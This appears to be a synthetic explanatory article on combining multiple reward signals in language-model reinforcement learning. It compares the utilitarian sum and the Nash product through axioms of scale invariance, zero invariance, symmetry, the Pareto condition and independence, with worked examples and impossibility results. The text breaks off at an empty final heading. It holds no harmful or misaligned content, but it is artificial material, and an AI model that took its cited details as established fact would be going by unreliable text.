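# Scale invariance and symmetry when combining several reward signals

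## The problem: several rewards, one policy, no common unit

Scale invariance and symmetry are two conditions on rules that turn several scores into a single ranking. A rule is scale invariant if its ranking stays the same when the unit of one score changes, and symmetric if its ranking stays the same when the scores are swapped. Both conditions come from welfare economics and bargaining theory, where the scores are people's utilities. Researchers now also apply them to training AI systems, where the scores are rewards from different raters or for different goals, and the units are often arbitrary choices in the scoring code.

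### How one model comes to have several rewards

A language model is a *policy*, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, developers sample responses from the policy, give each a number called a *reward*, and adjust the policy so that responses with high rewards become more probable. For a maths problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the response's answer with the known one. No such program exists for helpfulness, so developers train a second network, a *reward model*, on choices between pairs of responses and use its output as the reward. Many methods also keep a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this training, and penalise the policy for drifting from it. Developers can update the reference model during training. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest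 policy every 400 steps.

A *reward signal* is the number that a single rater, reward model or automatic check gives to each response. Averaging this number over prompts and the policy's responses to them gives an overall score for the policy.

Training runs often use several reward signals at once. The usual practice is simply to add them up, according to *GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, gave an accuracy reward and a format reward the same weight. It later added a language reward, the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, directly to the total.

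Adding reward signals together makes a point on one count as much as a point on any other. In the tool-calling experiment that Liu and colleagues ran, the format reward is 0 or 1 and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so the gap between worst and best is six points for correctness and one for format. That ratio may be a good one, but it follows from the ranges of the two checks and would change if someone rescaled either of them. Developers sometimes set the ratio by hand. A baseline in *OrderGrad* (2026) takes a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and subtracts a penalty proportional to the response's length. At 3,072 tokens the penalty is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty still hurt performance, and the outputs collapsed.

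A mismatch of units can also leave a signal with almost no effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting signal between 0 and 1 with a "self-certainty" signal whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the two were combined without first rescaling each, self-certainty contributed roughly ten times as much as the voting signal to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training adjustment.

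Some developers multiply the rewards instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used in GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, one reward model scores a response's helpfulness and another scores its safety, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product of the two scores. A clearly unsafe response has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

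Whether we combine rewards before or after averaging over responses changes the result for a product but not for a sum. Suppose a policy writes a fully helpful but unsafe response half the time and a safe but useless one the other half. Its average helpfulness and average safety are both 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. But the product for each response is 0, so the average of the products is also 0. Yuan and colleagues multiply the rewards for each response. Theoretical work on combining several people's rewards mostly multiplies averages, as *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does.

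In direct comparisons, neither adding nor multiplying rewards is consistently better. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three small models on two rewards, for format and for accuracy, and tested them on two sets of science questions. The product gave the higher overall score on one model (44.4 against 41.4) and the sum on the other two (63.2 against 54.3, and 68.7 against 67.6). They propose training a separate policy for each reward and blending the policies' outputs instead of merging the rewards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another alternative, Safe RLHF, which keeps safety costs separate from helpfulness rewards and balances the two through constrained optimisation. Merging the rewards requires an *aggregation rule*, which ranks policies using the list of rewards each one receives.

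### An example with three policies

Suppose two raters score three policies, X, Y and Z. Rater 1 likes X best, rater 2 likes Z best, and both find Y decent. The *utilitarian sum* ranks the policies by the sum of their rewards. The *Nash product* ranks them by the product of their rewards, each measured from a zero point, here 0.

| | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's score | 9 | 5 | 1 | |
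| Rater 2's score | 2 | 5 | 6 | |
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 7 | X |
| Product | 18 | 25 | 6 | Y |
| Sum, rater 2's scores doubled | 13 | 15 | 13 | Y |
| Product, rater 2's scores doubled | 36 | 50 | 12 | Y |
| Sum, 10 added to rater 2's scores | 21 | 20 | 17 | X |
| Product, 10 added to rater 2's scores | 108 | 75 | 16 | X |

Doubling rater 2's scores doesn't change rater 2's preferences. Z is still the favourite, and the step from X to Y is still three times the step from Y to Z. But the doubling puts Y ahead of X in the sum. The order by product stays the same, because every policy's product doubles. Adding 10 to rater 2's scores instead raises every sum by 10, so the order by sum stays the same, but X moves ahead of Y in the product.

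### The unit and the zero

A reward signal has a unit and a zero, as a temperature scale does, and the two can change separately. *Scale invariance* means that changing any one signal's unit, by multiplying the signal by a positive constant, does not change the ranking. *Zero invariance* means that shifting any one signal's zero, by adding a constant to the signal, does not change the ranking. In the table, the product has only scale invariance and the sum has only zero invariance.

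Neither result depends on the particular numbers. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on recommending food to households, gives a short proof that multiplying one signal by a constant multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. Adding a constant to one signal raises every policy's total by the same amount. Zhong and colleagues call these properties independence of individual scales and independence of individual zeros, and note that within a standard family of welfare formulas, only the Nash product has the first and only the sum has the second.

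The zero point of a reward scale is easy to overlook because most preference data don't determine it. Developers usually fit reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that a rater prefers the first. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the difference. Zhong and colleagues add such a constant to every party's reward to keep all values positive. They note that this leaves every comparison unchanged but can change which policy is best. In the three-policy example, adding 10 to both raters' scores gives X a product of 19 × 12 = 228 and Y a product of 15 × 15 = 225. Any constant above 7 puts X ahead.

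A reward's zero point can matter even when rewards aren't multiplied together. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, penalises over-long responses only when the reward model's raw score is positive. Adding a constant to every raw score would therefore change which responses are penalised, even though the reward model would still rank them in the same order.

Some tables of properties, including the one in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), list the Nash product as invariant to both kinds of change. This is correct for the formula that paper uses, which multiplies together the players' gains over their disagreement values, the payoffs they get if bargaining fails. Adding 10 to both rater 2's scores and rater 2's disagreement value leaves the gains at 2, 5 and 6, so Y stays ahead. But someone must supply the disagreement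 values as an extra input. They have a natural meaning in bargaining, but it is much less clear what the disagreement value would be for a format check.

### The other axioms

*Symmetry*, also called anonymity or impartiality, requires that the ranking stay the same when the signals swap places. If the two raters' scores are exchanged, X goes from (9, 2) to (2, 9), with the same sum and the same product. A rule that counts rater 2 double is not symmetric. It gives totals of 13, 15 and 13 on the original scores, which puts Y first, but 20, 15 and 8 after the swap, which puts X first. The totals 13, 15 and 13 also appear in the table, where they came from a plain sum after a change of unit. So the plain sum treats the numbers symmetrically, but whoever picks the units still decides how much each rater counts.

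The *Pareto condition* has two forms. Under the weak form, a policy ranks above another if it is better on every signal. Under the strong form, it ranks higher if it is better on at least one signal and worse on none. Neither form ranks X, Y and Z against each other, because the raters disagree about every pair. Both forms would rank Y above a policy at (4, 4), but only the strong form would rank it above one at (5, 4). The sum satisfies both forms, and so does the product as long as all rewards are positive. If a reward can be zero, the product violates the strong form, since (0, 5) and (0, 6) both have a product of 0. If a reward can be negative, the product can rank a worse outcome higher. With the reward ranges that Liu and colleagues used, a completely wrong tool call in the proper format would have a product of −3, while the same call in a broken format would have a product of 0 and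 rank higher.

*Independence* requires that the ranking of two policies depend only on the rewards of those two. The sum and the product both meet it. For example, X has 11 and Y has 10 whether or not anyone trained Z. Stastny and colleagues describe symmetry and the Pareto condition as relatively uncontroversial in the literature. Independence is less widely accepted, and developers can violate it when they normalise rewards.

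### Why the plain sum is not scale invariant

The plain sum of rewards is not scale invariant, as the doubled scores in the table show. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same point about the sum of several agents' reward functions, where doubling one function may change the best policy for the total. Short accounts of this subject sometimes state that scale invariance and symmetry lead to a sum of rewards, which is wrong if "sum" means the plain sum.

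A sum of *normalised* signals can be scale invariant. Range normalisation, for example, rescales each signal so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1. Rater 1's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and rater 2's become 0, 0.75 and 1. The totals are 1 for X, 1.25 for Y and 1 for Z. They don't depend on either rater's unit or zero point, so they stay the same if rater 2's original scores double or rise by 10.

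Normalisation violates independence. If Z, which came joint last, is removed, rater 1's normalised scores for X and Y become 1 and 0, and rater 2's become 0 and 1. The two policies now tie, although neither rater has changed their original scores for X or Y. Normalisation also assumes that the distance from worst to best is worth the same on every signal. That assumption is defensible, but it does not follow from the fact that units are arbitrary. No rule can satisfy symmetry, the Pareto condition and independence while also being unaffected by changes to the signals' units and zeros.

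### People and aspects of quality

The same formulas apply whether each signal stands for a person or group, or for an aspect of quality such as correctness, format or length. Zhong and colleagues use the first reading, in which each "party" is an individual or a group of stakeholders with lasting preferences. In the second, all the signals may reflect what a single developer wants. Alamdari and colleagues use a multi-objective decision process to represent several agents, assigning each objective to a different agent.

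When reward signals come from different people, there is a case for keeping them separate until someone has chosen a rule for combining them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) observes that a single reward model fit to annotators who disagree already aggregates their preferences. This can lose information. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half of a population gives three options the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three options, and the rewards for each sum to 1. The product is ¼ for the middle option and 0 for the others, so a rule that uses both sets of rewards can find the compromise.

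The axioms also mean different things for people and for reward signals. Between people, symmetry is a principle of fairness, though Zhong and colleagues call their own equal weights "a modeling and normative choice". Fairness doesn't apply to a format check, so a developer can count it for less than correctness without wronging anyone. Scale invariance can discard information the developer wants to keep. If a developer deliberately chose the 0.2 weight on a length penalty, that number reflects the developer's priorities, and a rule that ignores units would throw it away. Units can carry information about people too. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) drops the invariance axiom when utilities record what each person would pay.

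Many real systems mix the two cases or fit neither neatly. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* learned from pairs of responses that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. Its signal therefore reflects a model's judgments, not a person's, about an aspect of quality that people care about.

The example leaves several questions open. Why should a developer choose only between a sum and a product, when many other formulas are possible? Is the unit of a reward signal really arbitrary, given how reward models learn from comparisons? Where should the product's zero lie, and what does a developer assume by normalising first? Training methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) rescale rewards again for every prompt, so it is also uncertain how much effect any combination rule still has during training. Even if the units were perfectly comparable, a developer would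 still have to decide whether every rater, or every objective, should count equally.

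## How the axioms lead to a sum or to a product

Many formulas can turn a list of rewards into one number, such as the lowest reward, the median, or the sum of the square roots. The sum and the product stand out because each gives the only ranking that meets a short list of axioms. Both lists contain symmetry, the Pareto condition and independence, but the list for the sum adds zero invariance and the list for the product adds scale invariance.

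The proofs come from welfare economics, where the numbers usually stand for people's utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) collect most of the proofs in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. They point out that the numbers need not be utilities and that the theory also applies to decisions with several objectives.

### From a table of scores to a ranking of lists

An aggregation rule receives a table of scores, with a row for each signal and a column for each policy. In principle it could use anything in that table, but the conditions of independence and Pareto indifference rule most of this out. Pareto indifference, usually counted as part of the strong Pareto condition, requires two policies to tie if they have the same reward on every signal.

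Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove that a rule that can handle any table meets both conditions exactly when it relies on one fixed ranking of lists of rewards. Whether (9, 2) ranks above (5, 6) then doesn't depend on which policies earned those rewards or which other policies were trained. The proofs below depend on this result because they compare lists from different tables.

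Symmetry also becomes simpler, since any list must tie with every reordering of it. Suppose (9, 2) ranked above (2, 9). Symmetry means the ranking must still hold after we swap the signals, so (2, 9) would also rank above (9, 2). These rankings contradict each other, so the two lists must tie.

### Zero invariance gives the sum

Suppose two policies have rewards (9, 2) and (5, 6), which both sum to 11. By symmetry, (9, 2) ties with its reordering (2, 9), so we can compare (2, 9) with (5, 6) instead. Zero invariance lets us subtract 2 from the first signal and 6 from the second in both lists, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). These are also reorderings of each other, so they tie, and so do (9, 2) and (5, 6).

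With more signals, the two steps may need repeating. The lists (7, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 8) both total 12. In ascending order they are (1, 4, 7) and (2, 2, 8). Subtracting the smaller number in each position leaves (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), or (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) in ascending order. Subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which tie. This never takes more rounds than there are signals. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit the argument to John Milnor, who published it in 1954.

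If two policies have different totals, the Pareto condition implies that the one with the higher total ranks higher. In the three-policy example, X has (9, 2) and Y has (5, 5). Subtracting half a point from each of X's rewards gives (8.5, 1.5), which has the same total as Y and so ties with it. X is better than (8.5, 1.5) on both signals, so X ranks above Y. This step needs only the weak Pareto condition. The proof also does not require *continuity*, the condition that tiny changes in rewards never make the ranking jump.

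Without symmetry, the axioms still lead to a sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that continuity, weak Pareto and zero invariance together allow only weighted sums with no negative weights. So zero invariance makes the rule additive, and symmetry only makes the weights equal.

The theorem can't justify adding signals whose units are arbitrary, because its axioms already imply that a point is worth the same on each signal. Symmetry ranks (0, 3) and (3, 0) equally, so three points on one signal are worth exactly three points on the other, and zero invariance extends this to every starting level. Blackorby and colleagues also consider taking this directly as an axiom, which they call *incremental equity*. Together with weak Pareto, it gives the sum without any invariance condition. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people would accept incremental equity as a principle of equity, but it follows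 from symmetry and zero invariance.

### Scale invariance gives the product

Now suppose that all rewards are positive and that the rule is scale invariant instead of zero invariant. Take (9, 2) and (6, 3), which both have a product of 18. Putting each pair's values in ascending order gives (2, 9) and (3, 6). Dividing the first signal by 2 and the second by 6 then gives (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), which tie by symmetry.

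The general proof uses logarithms. Multiplying a signal by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so a rule that is scale invariant for the rewards is zero invariant for their logarithms. Symmetry and the Pareto condition still hold for the logarithms, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. The previous theorem then applies, so the rule must rank policies by the sum of the logarithms, which is the logarithm of the product. In base 10, the logarithms of 9 and 2 are 0.954 and 0.301, and those of 6 and 3 are 0.778 and 0.477. Both pairs add up to 1.255.

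d'Aspremont and Gevers state the theorem with continuity and strong Pareto. They use these for the version without symmetry, which gives a product with each reward raised to its own fixed power. When symmetry holds, the logarithm step needs only what the theorem about the sum needed.

This result also assumes that the signals are comparable in some way. Under the product, raising one signal from 2 to 3 makes up for another falling from 9 to 6, because both change by a factor of 1.5. Such factors are meaningful only if each signal has a meaningful zero. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that scale invariance with a fixed zero still leaves the origin comparable between individuals. The product therefore needs comparable zeros rather than the comparable units that the sum needs. In John Nash's derivation from bargaining axioms, the disagreement values supply the zeros.

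### No symmetric rule can ignore both units and zeros

If a rule had both kinds of invariance, then by the two arguments above, (5, 6) and (6, 3) would each tie with (9, 2), and therefore with each other. By symmetry, (5, 6) would also tie with (6, 5), so (6, 5) would tie with (6, 3). This violates strong Pareto, because (6, 5) matches (6, 3) on the first signal and is higher on the second.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove something worse. Symmetry plus both kinds of invariance makes every list tie with every other, even if nobody assumes a Pareto condition. With two signals, the reason is easy to see. Whenever the signals disagree about two lists, a suitable change of units and zeros turns the lists into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie. Now take (9, 2) and (10, 3). The list (0, 100) is lower than both on the first signal and higher than both on the second, so it ties with both of them. Then (9,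 2) ties with (10, 3), which is better on both signals.

Giving up symmetry to save the Pareto condition leads to dictatorship, where one signal decides. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 established this for rules that use only each person's order of preference. Economists usually credit Amartya Sen with extending it to numerical utilities whose units and zeros are both arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers start their proof from the weighted sum, since zero invariance and weak Pareto already imply that a list with a higher weighted total ranks higher. If two signals both have positive weight, some policy ranks above another because its gain on the first signal outweighs its loss on the second. Measuring the second signal in a small enough unit makes the loss outweigh the gain, which reverses the ranking. Scale invariance rules this out, so only one signal can have a positive weight.

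### Rewards that can be negative

The theorem about the product assumed positive rewards. Many reward signals aren't always positive, including the tool-calling correctness reward described earlier and the raw scores of most reward models.

With mixed signs, symmetry and scale invariance already conflict with the weak Pareto condition:

1. By symmetry, (1, −1) ties with (−1, 1).
2. Doubling the first signal turns these lists into (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so these tie as well.
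3. By symmetry, (2, −1) ties with (−1, 2).
4. So (−2, 1) ties with (−1, 2), which is better on both signals.

This argument does not shift the zero point of any reward or assume continuity. Therefore, no symmetric, scale-invariant formula can avoid the Nash product's problems below zero.

The difficulty comes from mixing positive and negative rewards. If all the rewards are negative, the logarithm argument still works on their absolute values, and the resulting rule ranks smaller products of those values higher. It ranks (−1, −9), with a product of 9, above (−4, −4), with a product of 16, even though (−4, −4) has the better total. So the product can favour concentrating most of the loss in one signal, whereas with positive rewards it tends to favour balance.

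Dropping symmetry does not help much. Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that if a rule ranks all lists of real numbers, is continuous and scale invariant, and satisfies weak Pareto, then it is a strong dictatorship, meaning that one signal fixes the entire ranking, including ties. Their proof was long and relied on difficult functional equations. Nebel's *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (2023) gives a simpler proof, and its main idea can be explained with just two signals.

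Nebel first compares every list with (0, 0). A change of units can turn any list into any other list with the same pattern of signs, and it leaves (0, 0) unchanged. So the lists with a given pattern all rank above (0, 0), all rank below it, or all tie with it. They can't all tie, since some of them are better than others on both signals. By the Pareto condition, two positive rewards rank above (0, 0) and two negative rewards rank below it. The two mixed patterns, positive–negative and negative–positive, still have to be ranked.

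Suppose both mixed patterns rank below (0, 0). Then every list on the negative half of either axis, such as (0, −1), also ranks below (0, 0), because some mixed list beats it on both signals. By continuity, (0, −1) must also rank below lists close enough to (0, 0), including (−δ, 0) for some small δ. In the same way, (−δ, 0) ranks below (0, −ε) for some small ε. Now multiply the second signal by ε. This turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so by scale invariance (0, −ε) must rank below (−δ, 0), which contradicts the previous ranking.

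A parallel argument shows that the mixed patterns can't both rank above (0, 0). Exactly one of them does, and the signal that is positive in that pattern decides every comparison with (0, 0). The rest of the proof shows that the same signal decides comparisons between any two lists. Nebel also points out that scale invariance with a fixed zero is a weaker requirement than invariance to changes in both units and zeros, so the corresponding dictatorship results for continuous rules follow from this one.

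Relaxing continuity allows some other rules, such as ones that rank the patterns of signs in a fixed order and use a weighted product within each pattern. None of them is symmetric, because the argument from (1, −1) still applies. The product therefore requires both a known zero for each signal and that every policy under comparison score above zero on every signal.

### The sum and the product as power means

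The sum and the product belong to one family of formulas, the *power means*. For positive rewards r₁, …, rₙ and an exponent p, the power mean is

((r₁ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, which ranks policies as the Nash product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward. Lower exponents give more weight to whichever reward is lowest, as the earlier example with three policies shows.

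| Exponent p | X (9, 2) | Y (5, 5) | Z (1, 6) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.3 | X |
| 1 (sum) | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 | X |
| 0 (product) | 4.2 | 5 | 2.4 | Y |
| −1 | 3.3 | 5 | 1.7 | Y |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 2 | 5 | 1 | Y |

X and Y tie when the exponent p is about 0.6. The sum and the product are two points on a continuous range of exponents, so a developer who dislikes both could pick one between them.

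The family also has an axiomatic basis. *Separability* requires that signals on which two policies score equally do not affect how the two rank. If two policies are equally good at formatting, for example, their shared format score should not affect which ranks higher. The median violates separability. The lists (1, 5, 0) and (3, 3, 0) have medians of 1 and 3, but changing the third reward to 10 in both lists makes the medians 5 and 3, which reverses the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues prove that with at least three signals, any rule that satisfies separability, continuity, symmetry and strong Pareto must rank policies by applying the same increasing function to every reward and adding the results. If the rewards are positive and the ranking must also stay the same when all signals change units by the same factor, the function has to be a power or a logarithm, which gives the power means.

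The additive rules in this family differ in how comparable the signals must be, and Blackorby and colleagues work out exactly which changes of scale each rule allows. Under the sum, each signal's zero can be changed separately, but any change of unit must be the same for all signals. Applying their formula to logarithms shows that, under the product, each signal's unit can be changed separately, and all signals can be raised to the same positive power. Under the sum of square roots, the allowed change is to take each signal's square root, multiply it by a shared constant, add a constant and square the result. It is hard to think of a measuring scale for which this change would be natural. A developer who uses an intermediate exponent should therefore be ready to defend both the unit and the zero of each signal.

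Requiring that the ranking stay the same when all the zeros shift together already rules out most of the family. For three or more signals, d'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem that combines strong Pareto, separability and a weak form of symmetry with invariance to any change of unit and zero that all signals share. Apart from how they break ties, the only rules that meet these conditions are weighted sums and two extreme rules, which give absolute priority to the lowest reward or to the highest.

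Zhong and colleagues prove learning guarantees for the sum, the product and the minimum, and treat the choice among them as a normative decision separate from the statistics. The axioms can inform that decision only after someone has specified which features of the scores are meaningful.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum without any invariance axiom. He considered lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. For example, a policy that produces each of two responses half the time is a lottery.

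Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that the social ranking has the same form. Among other things, this means that if lottery A ranks above lottery B, it must still do so after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. He also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. The version in d'Aspremont and Gevers also requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries that this person ranks differently and everyone else finds equally good.

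Pareto indifference implies that the social value of a lottery depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. A fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries has the average of their lists, and because social value is also an expected utility, the mixture's social value is the average of theirs. Social value therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

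The Nash product of expected utilities fails the mixing requirement. The lists (9, 2) and (6, 3) tie with a product of 18. Mixing each half and half with (2, 9) gives (5.5, 5.5) and (4, 6), with products of 30.25 and 24. The first mixture ranks higher, although the original lists tied and were mixed with the same third list.

The theorem does not determine the weights because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling one person's utility function and halving that person's weight leaves the social ranking unchanged, so a weight of 2 means nothing until someone fixes the unit. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights, but strong Pareto makes them all positive. Getting equal weights requires adding symmetry and applying a single ranking of lists to every possible set of utility functions. This reintroduces the assumption that the units are comparable, and d'Aspremont and Gevers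 note that Harsanyi's model does not help in choosing them.

Critics have mostly attacked the requirement on the social ranking. In an example from Peter Diamond (1967), which Ben-Porath and others later extended, two people with identical tastes start with nothing, and there are three options. Under the first, one particular person gets a point for certain. Under the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets the point. Under the third, a coin toss decides whether both get a point or neither does. The expected total is 1 in each case, so the sum ranks all three equally. Many people prefer the third option to the second, because the two people always end up equal, and the second to the first, because each person has a chance.

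Products capture only part of this order. The product of the expected rewards is 0, 0.25 and 0.25 for the three options, which ranks the first option last but ties the other two. Multiplying the rewards in each outcome and then averaging gives 0, 0 and 0.5, which ranks the third option first but ties the other two. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss averaging an evaluation made before the coin lands with one made afterwards as a way to get the whole order. A developer who chooses between multiplying rewards per response and multiplying average rewards is therefore partly choosing which kind of inequality matters.

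### The product for policies in a Markov decision process

So far, each policy came with a finished list of rewards, but in reinforcement learning a policy often collects its rewards over many steps. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system is in some state and the policy chooses an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

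*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) extends the characterisation of the product to this setting. Each of n agents has a reward function that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy to an agent is the agent's expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, H. Mandal and Gan look for a measure of how good a policy is for the whole group, and require it to satisfy strong Pareto, symmetry, continuity and a condition on ratios.

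The ratio condition combines independence with scale invariance. Suppose one policy is worth 1.5 times as much as another to the first agent and two thirds as much to the second. Any other pair of policies with the same two ratios must then rank in the same order, even if the reward functions differ. If every state offers at least four actions, the only measures that meet all four requirements are the Nash product of the values and increasing functions of it, which rank policies identically.

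Mandal and Gan's proof reduces the problem to ranking lists of numbers. For any two lists, they construct reward functions under which always taking one action produces the first list and always taking another produces the second. A measure of policies then becomes a ranking of lists, and they adapt an argument that Kaneko and Nakamura published in 1979. To handle continuity, they average how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their values.

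They argue for the product as a fairness measure on the grounds that the alternatives fail basic axioms. The argument depends heavily on the ratio condition. If that condition were about differences in value instead of ratios, the sum would pass and the product would fail. The theorem also requires every value to be positive, but Mandal and Gan allow rewards of 0, and the product violates strong Pareto when a policy is worth 0 to some agent.

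Mandal and Gan prove that the policy that maximises the product of the agents' values gives every agent at least 1/n of what that agent would get under the policy that maximises the lowest value. They also study how fast an algorithm can learn the best policy when the transition probabilities are unknown, measuring its total shortfall across all training episodes. Their upper bound on the shortfall grows with H to the power n + 1 for the product and with H squared for the minimum. Much of that gap comes from scale, because a product of n values that can each reach H can itself reach H to the power n.

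### Which rules survive which changes

The table assumes independence, symmetry and weak Pareto throughout.

| Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| A separate change of zero for each signal | The sum |
| A separate change of unit for each signal, all rewards positive | The product |
| A separate change of unit for each signal, rewards of either sign | None |
| A separate change of both unit and zero for each signal | None |
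| One change of unit shared by all signals, all rewards positive | Every power mean, among others |
| One change of unit and one change of zero, both shared by all signals | The sum and the minimum, among others |

When signals have arbitrary units and zeros, a developer therefore has to add information that the signals don't contain. The developer can fix a zero point for each signal, make sure that every policy scores above it, and use the product. Alternatively, the developer can decide how many points on one signal are worth a point on another, convert the signals to a common scale, and add them.

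The remaining way to keep a complete, symmetric ranking that respects the Pareto condition is to give up independence, for example by adding range-normalised signals, a rule economists call relative utilitarianism. A developer who rejects all of these options can still use the Pareto condition alone. Changing a signal's unit or zero does not affect that condition, but it leaves policies such as X, Y and Z unranked.

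## Are reward scales arbitrary, and would that justify scale invariance?

The product follows from scale invariance, which people usually accept on the grounds that reward signals have arbitrary units. They reason that whatever produced a signal would fit just as well with a different unit, so doubling one signal's numbers must not change an aggregation rule's ranking. The premise is true of only some reward signals, and the inference is disputed even where the premise is true.

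### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The premise that reward scales are arbitrary is safest for rewards that a developer infers by watching an agent act, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The developer looks for a reward function under which the observed actions are the best available. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the corridor instead of the route through the kitchen. Rewards of 10 for the corridor and 6 for the kitchen would explain this, but so would 20 and 12, or 110 and 106. Watching the robot choose between risky routes would narrow down the possible rewards, for example by showing whether the gap between corridor and kitchen is larger than the gap between kitchen and stairs. But no such choice depends on the scale's unit or zero point.

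There is even more freedom in choosing rewards that arrive step by step. Suppose we give every location in the building a number and add the change in that number during each step to the step's reward. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the additions over a whole trip equal the destination's number minus the starting location's, whichever route the robot takes. So they never change which route is best, though they can completely change the rewards for individual steps.

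All this assumes an agent that never makes mistakes, but people do make mistakes when they compare responses, and their error rate gives their rewards a unit.

### The Bradley–Terry unit measures consistency

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their rewards. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-reward response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

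Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary and can be set separately for each prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 40 from every response to another, and the model would predict the same choices. These shifts don't affect how the sum of the rewards ranks policies, because every policy answers the same prompts and so receives the same shifts.

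The unit of reward is not arbitrary. Doubling every reward would raise the predicted chance that a rater prefers one option to another from, for example, 73% to 88%, and with enough comparisons a developer could tell which prediction was right. Someone could rewrite the formula so that a reward gap of 10 meant 73%, but that would only change the notation, and the change would apply to every rater alike.

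*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an equivalent version of the model that makes it easier to see what the unit measures. Each response has a utility for the rater. When the rater compares two responses, the model adds a random error to each utility, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The model always draws these errors from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.28, so it measures utility relative to the size of a rater's errors. If a second rater cares just as much about quality but makes errors twice as large, that rater's fitted gaps will be half as large.

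Carelessness can also distort the scale in ways that a change of unit can't undo. Suppose a rater whose true gaps are 1 and 3 picks at random on a fifth of comparisons. The rater now chooses the better response 68% and 86% of the time, which corresponds to fitted gaps of 0.8 and 1.8. The larger gap is now about 2.4 times the smaller one, down from three times.

The fitting procedure affects the unit too. If one response beats another in all ten comparisons, a larger reward gap always makes those results more probable under the model, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Developers avoid this with *regularisation*, such as a penalty on large values, or by stopping training early. If the fit maximises the log-probability of the ten results minus half the square of the gap, the gap is 1.6. With a penalty a tenth of that size, it is 3.4, although the rater's choices are the same.

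Most reward models learn from many raters, so the unit reflects disagreement between raters as well as each rater's errors. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer one option, with a gap of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. If the minority's gap is 10, the average gap is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, which favours the minority's option. But the majority's option wins about 51% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is about 0.05 and favours the majority's option, however strong the minority's preference becomes.

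Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result for utilities that are linear in a response's features, when the differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit then recovers, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of the raters' utilities. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is 0.20 for a comparison that the rater decides the same way 73% of the time, and 0.05 at 95%. They conclude that in the limit the most confident raters have no influence on the fit. Their formula seems to imply instead that a very confident rater's influence levels off, much as it would in an ordinary vote, because the rater's weight eventually falls only about as fast as their utilities grow.

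Their remedy, the sign estimator, looks for the reward function whose ordering agrees with as many of the raters' choices as possible. If raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, it recovers the order of responses by average utility. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. But for linear utilities it recovers the average only up to a positive factor, so a developer who corrects the pooling problem this way gets a reward whose unit is arbitrary, unlike that of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

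### Ratings, checks and token counts

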